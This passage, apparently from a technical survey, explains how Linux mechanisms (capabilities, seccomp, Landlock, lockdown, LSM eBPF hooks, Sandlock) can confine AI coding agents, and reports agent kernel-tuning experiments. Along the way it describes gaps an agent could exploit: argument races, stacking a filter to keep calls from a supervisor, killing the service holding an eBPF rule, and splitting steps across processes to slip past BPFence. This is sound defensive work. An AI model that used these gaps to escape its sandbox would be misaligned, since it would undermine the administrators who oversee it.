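| Set the clock | `CAP_SYS_TIME` | Whole machine | Yes, if the hardware clock changes | Set the right time |
| Restart, or load another kernel | `CAP_SYS_BOOT` | Whole machine | A kernel loaded this way lasts until the next ordinary start | Restart normally; unsaved work is lost |
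| Attach capabilities to a program's file | `CAP_SETFCAP` | Every process that runs the file | Yes | Remove them from the file |
| Edit the boot configuration | Write access to the boot files | Whole machine | Yes | Restore the files and restart |

A restart clears most of these changes, so it is a fairly dependable remedy when an administrator suspects an agent of damaging the running kernel. It fails if the agent can also write the files the machine reads at start-up. An agent that can tune a running server but not edit those files is therefore much easier to recover from than one that can do both, even if the two can change the same settings.

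Stopping the agent is a less dependable remedy than restarting the machine. With eBPF, whether stopping the agent removes the program depends on how the agent attached it. Gbadamosi and colleagues describe links, kernel objects that tie an attachment to a file descriptor. The kernel detaches the program when the last descriptor for its link closes, so ending the agent's process undoes the change if the agent held the only descriptor and had not pinned the link.

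### Why the division is coarse

Most capabilities, like `CAP_CHOWN`, don't restrict which resource the process acts on or what value it chooses. Some cover largely unrelated operations, and `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` is the extreme case. An agent granted it to mount a disk can also turn off swap, set disk quotas, rename the machine, administer many device drivers and exceed the system-wide limit on open files.

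Some capabilities are broad partly because of the advice that kernel developers get. The Linux manual recommends putting a new feature under an existing capability where possible, to keep the number of capabilities manageable, and the capability sets have room for only 64 flags in any case. The manual describes `CAP_SYS_PACCT`, which controls only process accounting, as probably a mistake. It also urges developers to avoid `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` because a vast proportion of the kernel's capability checks already depend on it, and says it could plausibly be called "the new root".

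Kernel developers have since created narrower capabilities for some of the operations that `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` permits. Linux 5.8 added `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_PERFMON`, which covers performance monitoring, and Linux 5.9 added `CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE`. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` still includes everything these three permit. An administrator can now give a monitoring agent fewer permissions than before, but the new capabilities don't restrict an agent that needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` for another reason.

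Several other capabilities amount to full root in practice, because each gives control over something that root or the kernel relies on. `CAP_SYS_MODULE` lets a process load code into the kernel. `CAP_SYS_RAWIO` gives it direct access to hardware and, through special files, to memory. `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` lets it inspect and modify root's processes, `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` lets it bypass the permissions on files that root's programs rely on, and `CAP_SETUID` lets it take any user's identity. An agent with only one of these capabilities has few permissions but can gain the authority of root.

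An administrator might grant `CAP_SYS_BOOT` so that an agent can restart a server after an update, but it also lets the agent switch to a different kernel with `kexec_load`. By contrast, `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` only lets a program listen on network ports numbered below 1024. Because capabilities differ this much in scope, how well each one limits an agent has to be assessed separately.

### Restrictions that a process cannot lift

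A launcher can start an agent with less power than its account would otherwise have. The bounding set is the oldest one-way restriction for doing this. A process with `CAP_SETPCAP` can remove capabilities from its own bounding set, but neither it nor its descendants can put them back.

Removing a flag from the bounding set does not remove it from the process's permitted set. The bounding set also has no effect on the first part of the `execve` rule, so a flag left in the inheritable set can return when the process executes a file that lists it as inheritable. To keep an agent from ever loading modules, a launcher has to clear `CAP_SYS_MODULE` from all the sets.

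Another group of switches, the securebits, can turn off the special treatment of user ID 0. When `SECBIT_NOROOT` is on, a root process no longer gains capabilities just by starting a program. Each switch has a lock that can't be released once set. These switches are useful for programs that need root's identity but few of its powers, which may include a broker.

A process can set the `no_new_privs` flag, available since Linux 3.5, without any privilege. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* page, once the flag is set, starting a program with `execve` will not let a process do anything it could not have done without that call. Programs that would normally run under their file owner's identity no longer do so, and file capabilities add nothing to the permitted set. Children inherit the flag, and no process can unset it.

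For an agent on an ordinary account, the main effect is that `sudo` stops working. `sudo` has to run as root, which the flag prevents, so the agent cannot use it even with the password. An auditor can check for the flag from outside the process, because a process's status file under `/proc` has had a `NoNewPrivs` line since Linux 4.10, according to the Linux man-pages' *PR SET NO NEW PRIVS* (2026).

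The `no_new_privs` flag does not remove privileges a process already has, so an agent that starts as root remains root. It also does not cover changes that happen without `execve`. A process with the right capability can still change its user ID, and any process can still receive open file descriptors from another. The second exception is useful in a design with a broker, which can pass the agent an open file even though the agent cannot become privileged. Some security modules tighten a program's limits when it starts, but the Linux kernel documentation warns that they may fail to do so under `no_new_privs`. An administrator who combines the two should check that the agent's profile has taken effect.

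### User namespaces and the dispute over them

Many development tasks, such as installing packages into a scratch system or setting up a test network, seem to need root. A user namespace lets a process be root for those purposes only. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* page, a process can have user ID 0 inside the namespace and an ordinary ID outside it. A process that creates a user namespace gets every capability inside it and has none in the namespace it left.

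Those capabilities apply only to resources that belong to the new namespace. With `CAP_NET_ADMIN` in that namespace, an agent can configure a network namespace that it created, but not the host's network. Setting the clock, loading a module, creating a device file and mounting a file system from a disk all require the relevant capability in the initial namespace, which the kernel creates at boot.

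A process that moves into a new user namespace gains capabilities there but cannot move back, because that would require `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the original namespace. The move does not hide the user's files, because the kernel translates the process's identity back to the outside one before it checks file permissions. An agent that is root in a namespace can therefore still read the private keys in its user's home directory unless something else prevents it.

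Since Linux 3.8, unprivileged processes have been able to create user namespaces, and people disagree about whether that was wise. Browsers and container tools use these namespaces to build sandboxes. Without them, such a tool needs a helper program that runs as root, and a bug in the helper can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Critics object that ordinary users can now reach kernel code for mounting and networking that only root could reach before. Bugs in that code used to matter little because only root could trigger them. Because of this risk, Ubuntu restricts by default which programs can use unprivileged user namespaces.

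The rules themselves have also had flaws. Before Linux 5.12, a root process without `CAP_SETFCAP`, the power to attach capabilities to files, could use a new user namespace to attach capabilities that took effect in the original namespace. Linux 5.12 fixed this by adding a condition on how user IDs in the two namespaces can be mapped to each other.

A sandbox is more useful for an agent than for most programs, but an agent also runs a lot of unreviewed code that might trigger a kernel bug. A reasonable compromise is for the launcher to create the namespace and then prevent the agent from creating more, using a seccomp filter or the kernel's limit on the number of namespaces. `no_new_privs` would not prevent this, because creating a namespace does not involve `execve`.

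### Delegating eBPF

Ordinary users could once load some kinds of eBPF program, but most distributions have now turned that off because of security vulnerabilities. In *SafeBPF*, Lim and Han (2024) counted 41 reported eBPF vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2023, of which 28 concerned memory safety, which the verifier is supposed to guarantee. One error in how the verifier tracked a number's range gave unprivileged users read and write access to all of the kernel's memory.

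The verifier has also become harder to check. It grew from 5,245 lines of code in March 2019 to 15,274 in May 2024, making it larger than the entire seL4 kernel. Researchers have formally verified parts of it, but it has no complete formal specification to verify the rest against. An administrator who gives an agent `CAP_BPF` therefore relies on a large program that occasionally fails, and `CAP_BPF` is safer than `CAP_SYS_MODULE` only as long as the verifier rejects unsafe programs.

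Lim and Han propose a second barrier that confines each eBPF program's memory accesses while it runs, with up to 4% overhead in their application benchmarks. They also report that the present ban commonly leads people who want eBPF inside an unprivileged container to use a privileged process instead, which grants far more than access to eBPF.

The BPF token, added to Linux in 2024, lets a privileged process delegate a limited set of eBPF operations. The privileged process prepares an instance of the eBPF file system for a particular user namespace and lists the commands, program types and attachment types it will allow. A process inside that namespace uses the file system to obtain a token, which is a file descriptor, and presents it when asking the kernel to load a program. The kernel then accepts capabilities that the process holds only inside its namespace, but just for the listed operations.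 Like an object capability, the token carries a right, but the process using it must also be in that namespace.

The token grants permission rather than imposing a permanent restriction, and closing it does not remove programs the agent has already loaded. It limits only the kind of program the agent can load, so an agent allowed to load network filters could load one that blocks all traffic. Tracing programs are poorly suited to delegation because many tracing hooks expose activity across the whole machine, regardless of the namespace the program came from.

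### Signed modules and lockdown

When loading a module, the kernel can check its signature using public keys it already holds. If a valid signature is not required, the kernel may still load an unsigned module and only mark itself as tainted. Lockdown, available since Linux 5.4, requires a valid signature or an equivalent integrity check.

Under lockdown, an agent with `CAP_SYS_MODULE` can still load any module signed with a trusted key, including the thousands of drivers in a typical distribution. It cannot load code it wrote itself unless it can also use a trusted signing key. A developer who asks an agent to build and test a driver might well leave such a key where the agent can use it, which would remove this protection.

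A signature shows who approved a module, but the module may still be unsafe. Lim and Han note that attackers have exploited a similar scheme for signed drivers. Signing works better against an agent that might write dangerous code than against one that looks for flaws in code someone else has approved.

Lockdown also limits legitimate diagnosis, and an agent that investigates performance problems could lose some of its best tools. According to the Linux manual, lockdown disables or restricts eBPF and kprobes, which attach code to almost any point in the kernel, and blocks the debugging file system entirely. When lockdown refuses an operation, the kernel logs the process and the feature, so an administrator can at least find out what the agent was trying to do.

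In the standard kernel, once lockdown is on, even root cannot lower it until the next restart. Some distributions have made an exception. The Linux manual that came with Fedora 33 mentions a key combination that could end lockdown from a physically attached keyboard, if the system allowed it. This exception adds little risk from an agent on a remote server, since the agent cannot press the keys.

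Writing 1 to `/proc/sys/kernel/modules_disabled` blocks all module loading and unloading until the machine restarts, regardless of module signatures or process capabilities. This suits machines that don't need to load modules after start-up.

### An agent asked to change `vm.swappiness`

When memory runs short, the kernel can free some by moving programs' data to swap space or by discarding cached copies of files that it can read again later. The `vm.swappiness` setting shifts the balance between the two. Van Riel and Morreale's *Documentation for /proc/sys/vm/* defines it as a rough measure of the relative cost of swapping and file access, from 0 to 200, with a default of 60. At 100 the kernel treats the two costs as equal, and lower values mean that swapping costs more.

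Van Riel and Morreale also give a way to calculate a value for swappiness. If swap is twice as fast as the file system, then x + 2x = 200, and the setting should be 2x, or about 133. In general, if swap is k times as fast, the setting should be 200k/(k + 1). The default of 60 corresponds to k ≈ 0.43, so it suits a machine on which swapping takes a little over twice as long as file access. The calculation gives only a starting point, since van Riel and Morreale say that the best value depends on the workload and has to be found by experiment, a job that a user might reasonably give to an agent.

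The agent would have to write to `/proc/sys/vm/swappiness`, and no capability permits that, because the kernel checks the process's user and group IDs instead. In the code that Yang (2021), in *[PATCH] sysctl* tried to change, a process gets the owner's access to a setting if its effective user ID is 0 on the host, the group's access if it belongs to group 0, and everyone else's access otherwise. Only the owner can write to `vm.swappiness`, so a process with user ID 0 could change it even with no capabilities. The kernel would refuse the write from a process under an ordinary account even if it held all 41 capabilities, although with `CAP_SETUID` the process could first become root.

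The kernel has kept this arrangement despite several attempts to change it. Hemminger (2008), in *[PATCH] sysctl*, proposed testing a capability instead of the user ID, but later versions of the code still test the ID. Biederman (2012), in *[PATCH 39/43] userns*, limited the test to root on the host, so root inside a user namespace does not pass. Yang wanted the kernel to compare the process with the recorded owner of each settings file, so that a container's root could change a network setting. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, replied that his own container could already change it, and rejected the patch because it would alter the security requirements for every setting.

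Brauner's container succeeded because network settings have an exception. A process with `CAP_NET_ADMIN` over a network namespace has the same access to that namespace's settings as root. Biederman's *net* patch corrects the check that grants this access. Memory settings have no such exception because the whole machine shares one pool of memory. An agent confined to a user namespace can therefore change its own network settings but not `vm.swappiness`.

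Running the agent as root on the host would work, but it would permit much more. The neighbouring file `min_free_kbytes` sets the minimum amount of memory to keep free. According to van Riel and Morreale, too high a value makes the machine run out of memory instantly, and a value below 1,024 leaves it prone to deadlock. Setting `panic_on_oom` to 2 halts the entire system when a single container exhausts its memory allowance. Root also owns most of the system's files, and each program the agent started would receive every capability in the bounding set.

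A broker could offer the agent a single operation that takes a whole number from 10 to 100 and writes it to `vm.swappiness`. By the formula, that range covers machines on which swapping takes from one to nineteen times as long as file access. It excludes 0, at which the kernel puts off swapping until free memory and cached files have fallen below a threshold, and values above 100, which only make sense where swap is unusually fast. A bad choice could still slow the machine for everyone, but the agent could not change any other setting through the broker, and an administrator could undo its last change by writing one number.

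The broker has to do the writing itself. Giving the agent an open file descriptor, as in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, would not work here because, in the code Yang quotes, the kernel checks the process's identity again when the process writes.

Since the test ignores capabilities, a launcher can remove all of them from the broker, lock the securebits and set `no_new_privs`. A faulty broker then could not load a module, mount a disk or restart the machine. It could not change `mmap_min_addr` either, a protective setting in the same directory that also requires `CAP_SYS_RAWIO`. But it would still have user ID 0, so it could still write to `panic_on_oom` or to any ordinary file that root owns. Removing capabilities cannot prevent this, so confining the broker to one file takes a mechanism that restricts file access directly, such as Landlock.

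## Kernel rules: how system calls are filtered and access is denied

A process that gives up its capabilities can still have other power, such as the `vm.swappiness` broker's access to root's files, and Linux has several mechanisms for removing it. A seccomp filter determines whether the kernel carries out each system call a process makes. Landlock lets even an unprivileged process give up access to files and some network operations. Security modules and eBPF programs can refuse an operation after the kernel has identified the file or process it affects. On their own, these mechanisms can only restrict what a process's user ID and capabilities allow.

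### What a seccomp filter decides

A seccomp filter is a small program that a process gives to the kernel, written in an older and simpler instruction set than eBPF's. The kernel runs it at the start of every system call the process makes. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*, the filter receives the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six 64-bit arguments. It can read these values but not change them, and it keeps no record of earlier calls.

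The filter then returns one of eight verdicts, listed here from the highest precedence to the lowest:

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill the process | Ends the whole process without carrying out the call |
| Kill the thread | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter chose |
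| Notify | Holds the call while a separate supervisor process decides |
| Trace | Passes the call to an attached debugger, or fails it if there is none |
| Log | Carries out the call and records it |
| Allow | Carries out the call |

Returning an error is usually the most practical way to deny an agent's system call, because the shell keeps running and can report the error. Killing the process makes more sense for a call that no legitimate tool would make.

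### A filter for a coding agent

A launcher could start a coding agent under a filter that refuses to load modules, replace the kernel, mount file systems or load eBPF programs. In words, the filter would do this:

1. Read the architecture code. If it is not the one for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, kill the process.
2. Read the call number. If it belongs to x32, an alternative set of numbers on the same processors, kill the process.
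3. If the call is `init_module` or `finit_module`, return the error "operation not permitted".
4. If it is `kexec_load` or `kexec_file_load`, return the same error.
5. If it is `mount`, `fsmount`, `move_mount` or `open_tree`, return the same error.
6. If it is `bpf`, return the same error.
7. Allow any other call.

The architecture check matters because one kernel may accept several system call numbering schemes. On the same machine, `mount` is call 165 for a 64-bit program but call 21 for a 32-bit program. In the 64-bit scheme, call 21 is a harmless query about file permissions, so a filter that blocked only call 165 would let a 32-bit program mount a disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* calls a missing architecture check the biggest pitfall in using seccomp.

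This filter lists forbidden calls, but the Linux man-pages strongly recommend listing permitted calls instead. Step 5 shows why. Linux had a single `mount` call for decades, then added a group of calls that do the same job in smaller steps, so an old filter that named only `mount` would allow them. A program can also sometimes disguise a forbidden argument. The filter receives all 64 bits of a number, but some calls use only the lower 32, so a filter that refuses one exact value can allow the same value with extra bits set in the upper half.

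But a list of permitted calls is hard to write for a coding agent, which runs compilers, package managers and each project's test suite. If the list omits a call that some tool rarely makes, a build may fail even though testing found no problem. The system calls behind an ordinary library function can also change. In version 2.26 of the standard C library, for example, the function for opening a file switched from `open` to `openat`. A sensible compromise is probably to start from an existing container profile, since most are already lists of permitted calls, and then check that it does not permit the calls in steps 3 to 6.

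The kernel would refuse most of these operations from an ordinary account even without a filter. The filter matters if the agent runs as root, because it applies to root too, or if the agent has gained capabilities inside a user namespace. It also keeps the agent away from kernel code that may contain bugs, which is the purpose the Linux kernel documentation gives for seccomp. The same page warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox".

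### Why the filter stays in place

The seccomp interface has operations for adding filters but none for removing them. A new process inherits its parent's filters and keeps them when it starts another program, so an agent cannot escape them by launching a new shell. A privileged debugger outside the sandbox can still suspend the filters.

To add a filter, a process needs either `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in its user namespace or the `no_new_privs` flag. Without this rule, an ordinary user could attach a malicious filter and then start a program that runs as root. The Linux man-pages describe a filter that intercepts the call a program uses to give up root's identity, skips it, and reports success. The program would then keep running with all its privileges, even though the call to drop them had appeared to succeed.

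A process can have many filters. The kernel runs all of them on every system call, newest first, and applies the verdict with the highest precedence. If the launcher's filter returns an error for `mount` and the agent later adds a filter that allows everything, the call still returns an error. But an added filter can keep an attempted call out of a supervisor's record. If the launcher's filter would notify the supervisor about a call and the agent's filter returns an error for it, the error takes precedence and the supervisor isn't notified. The agent gains little else from this, because the kernel doesn't carry out the call.

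The filter applies only to system calls that the agent's own processes make. It doesn't affect what other programs do at the agent's request, so it limits the agent's permission more than its authority. For example, an agent running as root that cannot call `init_module` could still edit the maintenance script that root runs every night so that the script loads a kernel module.

### Why a filter cannot judge a file path

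A seccomp filter cannot allow an agent to open files in its project while blocking those in `/etc`. When a program calls `openat`, it passes the path as a pointer, the address in the program's memory where the text of the path begins. The filter receives this address but cannot read the text.

A filter could not safely check a file path by reading it from the program's memory, because another thread that shares the memory could change the path after the check. For example, one thread calls `openat` with a pointer to the text `/home/dev/project/notes.txt`, and a checker reads the text and approves it. Another thread then overwrites the text with `/etc/passwd` before the kernel reads it, and the kernel opens a file that the checker never approved. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. Seccomp avoids it by not following pointers, so its filters can check only arguments passed as plain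 numbers.

The advice to stop an agent from creating more user namespaces requires different rules for older and newer system calls. The older `unshare` and `clone` take their options as a number, so a filter can check for the option that creates a user namespace. The newer `clone3` takes a pointer to a structure that contains the options. The filter cannot read that structure, so it has to refuse `clone3` altogether. If the filter returns the error for a nonexistent call, the C library falls back on `clone`.

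Researchers learned about these races from earlier sandboxes. Janus, built at Berkeley in the 1990s, monitored a program's system calls from another process and decided which to allow. Garfinkel's 2003 study, *Traps and Pitfalls*, catalogued how such tools go wrong. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, single out two of these problems: races over arguments, and indirect paths to a resource that the tool was meant to block. Watson showed in 2007 that the races were practical to exploit by changing the arguments of calls after several tools had checked them.

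### Landlock

To restrict file access safely, the check has to happen after the kernel has found the file that a path refers to. Landlock does this. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes how a process sets up a restriction in three steps:

1. It creates a ruleset and lists the kinds of action that the ruleset will handle, such as writing files or connecting to TCP ports. Landlock will refuse every action of these kinds unless a rule allows it.
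2. It adds rules. A rule for files names a directory or a single file and the actions it allows there. A rule for the network names a port.
3. It enforces the ruleset on itself.

For a coding agent, the launcher might allow reading and executing under `/usr`, reading and writing under the project directory, and TCP connections to port 443. The agent's child processes inherit these limits. No process can remove them, but a process can restrict itself further.

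By default, a Landlock ruleset restricts only the thread that enforces it and that thread's later children. A harness already running several threads could therefore leave some of them unrestricted. Since version 8 of Landlock, a process can apply a ruleset to all its threads at once. On older versions, it is safer to enforce the ruleset before the harness starts.

Each ruleset that a process enforces adds a layer, up to a limit of 16. A layer allows an action if any of its rules along the file's path allows it, but the action is permitted only if every layer allows it. Suppose a harness can write anywhere in a project, and it starts a sub-agent with a second layer that allows writing only in the project's `docs` directory. The sub-agent can then write only in `docs`, even if it adds a third layer that allows writing everywhere, because the second layer still applies. This gives sub-agents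 the attenuated permissions that Li and colleagues found missing in current products.

Rules within a layer only add permissions, so an administrator cannot allow a directory and then exclude part of it. For example, an agent allowed to read a user's whole home directory can also read the private keys stored there. To keep the keys unreadable, the administrator has to list each permitted subdirectory in the ruleset instead.

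The kinds of action that Landlock can handle have grown with each version:

| What a ruleset can restrict | Since version |
|---|---|
| Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files | 1 |
| Moving or linking files between directories | 2 (version 1 always refused this) |
| Cutting a file short | 3 |
| TCP ports | 4 |
| Commands to device drivers | 5 |
| Signals, and connections to abstract Unix sockets, outside the sandbox | 6 |
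| Connections to Unix sockets that have a file path | 9 |
| UDP ports | 10 |
| Use of Linux capabilities and of new namespaces | 12 |

The rule about Unix sockets with a path matters for agents because many services that run as root accept requests through such sockets. For example, a program that can connect to the socket of Docker's main service can usually start a container with access to the whole disk. On a kernel with an older version of Landlock, an agent that could not write to root's files directly might still have been able to change them through that socket.

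Version 12 lets a ruleset block the use of a capability however the process got it, which closes the gap that `no_new_privs` leaves around user namespaces. Salaün recommends restricting capabilities and namespaces together, because a process can create a user namespace without any capability. The process's capability sets still list capabilities that Landlock will block, so an auditor who checks only those sets could overestimate what the process can do.

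The current version of Landlock still has gaps. It cannot restrict calls that change a file's permissions or owner, or calls that only retrieve information about a file, so an agent can learn that a file exists and how large it is without being able to read it. Network rules cover ports but not addresses, so an agent that may connect to port 443 can reach an attacker's server as well as a company's code repository. Files that a process opened before it enforced the ruleset also stay open, so a badly written launcher could pass the agent a descriptor for a file that the ruleset was meant to protect.

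That last behaviour is useful for the `vm.swappiness` broker. At startup, the broker can open the settings file for writing, then enforce a Landlock ruleset that stops it from opening `panic_on_oom` or any other file for writing. It keeps the writable descriptor it already has. The broker still has user ID 0, so it owns root's files and could make one of them writable by everyone. Landlock cannot stop this, but a seccomp filter can refuse the whole family of `chmod` calls, whichever file they refer to, because the broker has no reason to change any file's permissions.

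The version numbers also matter to whoever deploys an agent. A ruleset restricts only the kinds of action that it lists, and a program has to leave out any kind that the running kernel doesn't support. Salaün advises developers to enforce whatever is available, because some protection is better than none. This is good advice for a media player, but silently losing an agent's socket rule could make its other restrictions ineffective, so the launcher should probably not start the agent in that case. The current documentation also describes newer versions than many machines support. Wang and Zheng tested on Linux 6.18, which provided version 7.

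### Hooks that refuse and probes that only observe

Landlock is one of several Linux security modules, along with SELinux, AppArmor and lockdown. They all use LSM hooks, which are points in the kernel where a security module can refuse an operation just before it happens. When a program opens a file, the kernel copies the path into its own memory, finds the file, and calls the hook. The module's decision applies to the file the kernel found, so changing the program's copy of the path afterward has no effect.

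Privileged users can also attach eBPF programs to these hooks to enforce access rules and keep audit records across the whole machine, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*. If a program returns an error, the kernel refuses the operation. An administrator can therefore write a rule for agents without building a new security module or restarting the machine.

A rule loaded as an eBPF program is easier to remove than a seccomp filter or a Landlock ruleset. Unless someone has pinned the program's link, an agent that can kill the service that loaded the rule might remove the rule too. An agent with enough privilege to manage eBPF programs could remove it directly. These rules therefore depend on other mechanisms to protect them from the agent.

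Many monitoring tools attach eBPF programs to kprobes or tracepoints (fixed points in the kernel that report events) rather than to LSM hooks. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) separates events that the kernel can control from those it can only observe, and puts only LSM hooks in the first group. A program on a tracepoint can raise an alarm after an agent has deleted a file, which is useful to an investigator. It is a poor defence against an agent that loads a kernel module, because the module may disable the monitor before the alarm is raised.

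Galletta built BPFence, a tool that applies this distinction before a rule runs. An administrator writes a policy in a small language, and the compiler rejects any policy that calls for blocking an event the kernel can only observe. Galletta proved that the monitor produced from each accepted policy matches the policy's formal meaning. The proof is useful in practice because the tools in use today define their rules only by how the software behaves.

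BPFence can also base decisions on earlier events, which seccomp cannot. In Galletta's main example, a process reads a private SSH key, connects to port 22 on another machine, and then tries to run a program. Each step is common in legitimate software, but together they suggest an intruder moving from one machine to the next. The policy records the first two steps and kills the process when it attempts the third.

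This example keeps a separate record for each process, and Galletta assumes that an attacker does not spread the steps over several processes. Agents do so even when they are not trying to evade the policy, because they normally run each shell command as a new process. An agent could read the key with one command and connect with another, and the policy would treat the two processes as unrelated. A version for agents would have to keep one record for the whole container or for all the agent's descendant processes.

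### Sandlock: fixed rules with a supervisor for the rest

Some decisions depend on facts that exist only while the agent is running, such as a connection's destination address. Sandlock, an open-source sandbox for agents by Wang and Zheng, combines fixed kernel rules with a supervisor that makes these decisions. It needs no root access, containers or disk images.

Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point where it can be decided correctly. Directories, TCP ports and limits on signals are known in advance, so Landlock enforces them. A seccomp filter blocks calls that the agent should never make. For the remaining cases, such as connections to particular hosts, the filter returns the "notify" verdict and the supervisor decides. If none of these layers can enforce a rule without a race, Sandlock refuses the operation. It also refuses to run on a kernel with a Landlock version below 6.

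The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the notification mechanism. The kernel suspends the calling thread and sends the supervisor the same values that the filter received. The supervisor is an ordinary process, so it can follow a pointer by reading the caller's memory through a file under `/proc`. It must then check that the call is still waiting, because the caller might have died and another process might have taken its process ID. Finally, the supervisor either supplies its own result, so that the kernel never executes the call, or tells the kernel to execute it.

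If a seccomp supervisor lets a system call continue, the kernel reads the caller's memory again, and that memory may have changed since the supervisor checked it. Because of this race, the Linux man-pages say that developers must not use seccomp user notification to make security policy decisions. It is meant to let the supervisor act on the caller's behalf.

Sandlock mostly keeps to that purpose. When an agent tries to connect to a server, the supervisor copies the address into its own memory and checks the copy. It then duplicates the agent's socket and connects to the copied address itself. Changing the original address after the copy is made doesn't affect the connection, because the kernel does not read the original again.

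Starting a program is harder, because `execve` replaces the program in the process that calls it, and the supervisor cannot do that for another process. Sandlock therefore lets this call go ahead. Before reading the program's arguments, the supervisor freezes every other thread and process that could alter the same memory. It also tracks process creation so that no new process can appear unnoticed during the check. If the system does not permit freezing, Sandlock refuses to start the program. Sandlock does not check file paths in this procedure and relies on Landlock for them.

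The design seems to answer the objection in the manual, but only if the supervisor finds every process that shares the memory, because missing one would reopen the race. Wang and Zheng also warn against relying on the arguments to block programs, because a rule that looks for the name `curl` will miss a renamed copy. They instead use the arguments to recognise when the work enters a new phase. For example, installing packages needs the network but running tests often does not, so the supervisor can withdraw network access for the rest of the run when the test program starts.

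A supervisor with more privilege could broker an agent's changes to the kernel. In an example from the Linux man-pages, a container lacks the capability to mount a file system, so a supervisor that has it performs the mount. An agent could likewise run the ordinary `mount` command, and the supervisor would carry out only those on a list of approved mounts. Like any broker, the supervisor could become a confused deputy if it accepted whatever path the agent named.

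Sandlock can also make changes to files reversible. The supervisor intercepts the calls that modify files and redirects the changes to a separate directory. When the agent reads a file, it gets the changed version if there is one and the original otherwise. At the end, the user can merge the changes, discard them, or set them aside to inspect. This would protect a source tree from a mistaken `rm -rf`, but it can't undo messages the agent has already sent over the network. It also does little for kernel state, since a loaded module or a new firewall rule is not a file that the supervisor can restore.

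### What the Sandlock measurements cover

Most of the published measurements concern speed, and they come from Sandlock's own developers on one workstation. Running `echo` took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock, roughly 5 more than without it. Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock, or about a quarter of a second. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so that delay would be noticeable.

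Wang and Zheng also ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. It handled about 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, which is within the variation between runs. Read requests were marginally faster under Sandlock, presumably also because of noise. This test used the default fixed rules, so the kernel handled nearly all the calls without involving the supervisor. The result shows that the fixed rules add little overhead, but it doesn't establish this for the whole system.

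In another of Wang and Zheng's tests, the supervisor had to relay every network message, and the median round trip for a small message rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The added delay hardly matters for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but it could matter more for a test suite that sends many small messages to a local database. They give no timings for reversible file changes, although installing a large set of packages would send thousands of calls through the supervisor. They offer a special file system as an alternative that avoids this traffic.

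There is much less evidence for security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, each attempting one action and comparing the outcome with the policy. Four concerned reading and writing files, two concerned network connections, two tested whether one stage of a job could read another stage's private data, and two tested limits on processes and memory. All ten outcomes matched the policy. None of the checks involved changing an argument while the supervisor was checking it, so the claim that Sandlock is safe from such races rests only on its design. The limits on memory and processes also depend on the supervisor's own counting, and Wang and Zheng say that the kernel's control groups are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

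They exclude attacks on the kernel itself, since every process in the sandbox uses the same kernel as the rest of the machine. For hostile programs from several customers on one server, they recommend a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Sakkinen, who develops a similar tool called Landstrip, likewise suggests running such a sandbox inside a disposable container, so that the tool protects the user's files and the container protects the system.

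### Enforcing a rule and choosing one

Kernel documentation describes how Linux applies a rule, and performance measurements show whether the rule's overhead is low enough to keep it enabled, but neither shows whether an administrator chose the right rule. The coding agent's filter correctly blocks the four kinds of kernel change it was written to block. But it has to allow `openat` and `write`, because almost every program uses them, and those calls can also change kernel settings. An agent running as root under this filter could still set `panic_on_oom` to 2 and put the whole machine at risk.

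The filter may also be too strict. Blocking `bpf` denies the agent some of the same diagnostic tools that lockdown restricts, and the user may have asked for that kind of diagnosis. Sandlock's ten checks compared each outcome with the policy, not with what the agent needed, so the results would have been just as good if the policy had given the agent a directory full of passwords. An administrator could run the agent for a week under a filter that logs its calls to learn which ones its tools make, but someone would still have to decide which of those calls the agent should be allowed to make even if a web page misleads it.

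## Experiments: agents that tune the kernel and write its schedulers

Several research groups have let language models change kernel settings, choose build options or write whole schedulers. Their experiments mostly measure speed, but each system limits the model at a different point, so the results also give some evidence about which limits work.

### A coding agent with full permissions

In one trial, Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Code full permissions and set no limits. The agent started in an empty folder and had to write a first-in, first-out scheduler, which runs waiting processes in the order they arrived. This is about the simplest scheduling policy possible, and they estimate that an expert would typically need five minutes to write it.

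The one successful attempt of the three took 33 minutes, 221 calls to the model and more than 15 rounds of revision, and cost about $6. The resulting scheduler was slower than the Linux default on some workloads. Another attempt produced only pseudo-code, and the third produced, instead of a scheduler, a tool that records scheduling events.

A more skilled model would still need root to load its scheduler, and with root and a shell it could change anything else on the machine while debugging.

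### How sched_ext runs a scheduler

Since version 6.12, Linux has included sched_ext, which lets a privileged user load a scheduler as an eBPF program while the machine is running. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, describe how it works. The kernel calls the program's functions at fixed points:

- `select_cpu` can choose a processor core for a process that has just woken up.
- `enqueue` puts a process that is ready to run into a queue.
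- `dispatch` moves a process from a queue to a core that has nothing to do.

A first-in, first-out scheduler can add every process to the end of one shared queue in `enqueue` and take the process at the front in `dispatch`. The loader, usually written in Rust or C, also reads the scheduler's statistics. Practical schedulers are much larger. Zhang and colleagues counted 71,278 lines of code across 14 published ones, the largest of which has over 16,000.

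The kernel removes the eBPF scheduler and returns to its default scheduler, EEVDF, if the eBPF scheduler causes an error, the program that loaded it exits, or a process that is ready to run waits too long. The limit is 30 seconds unless the eBPF scheduler sets a shorter one.

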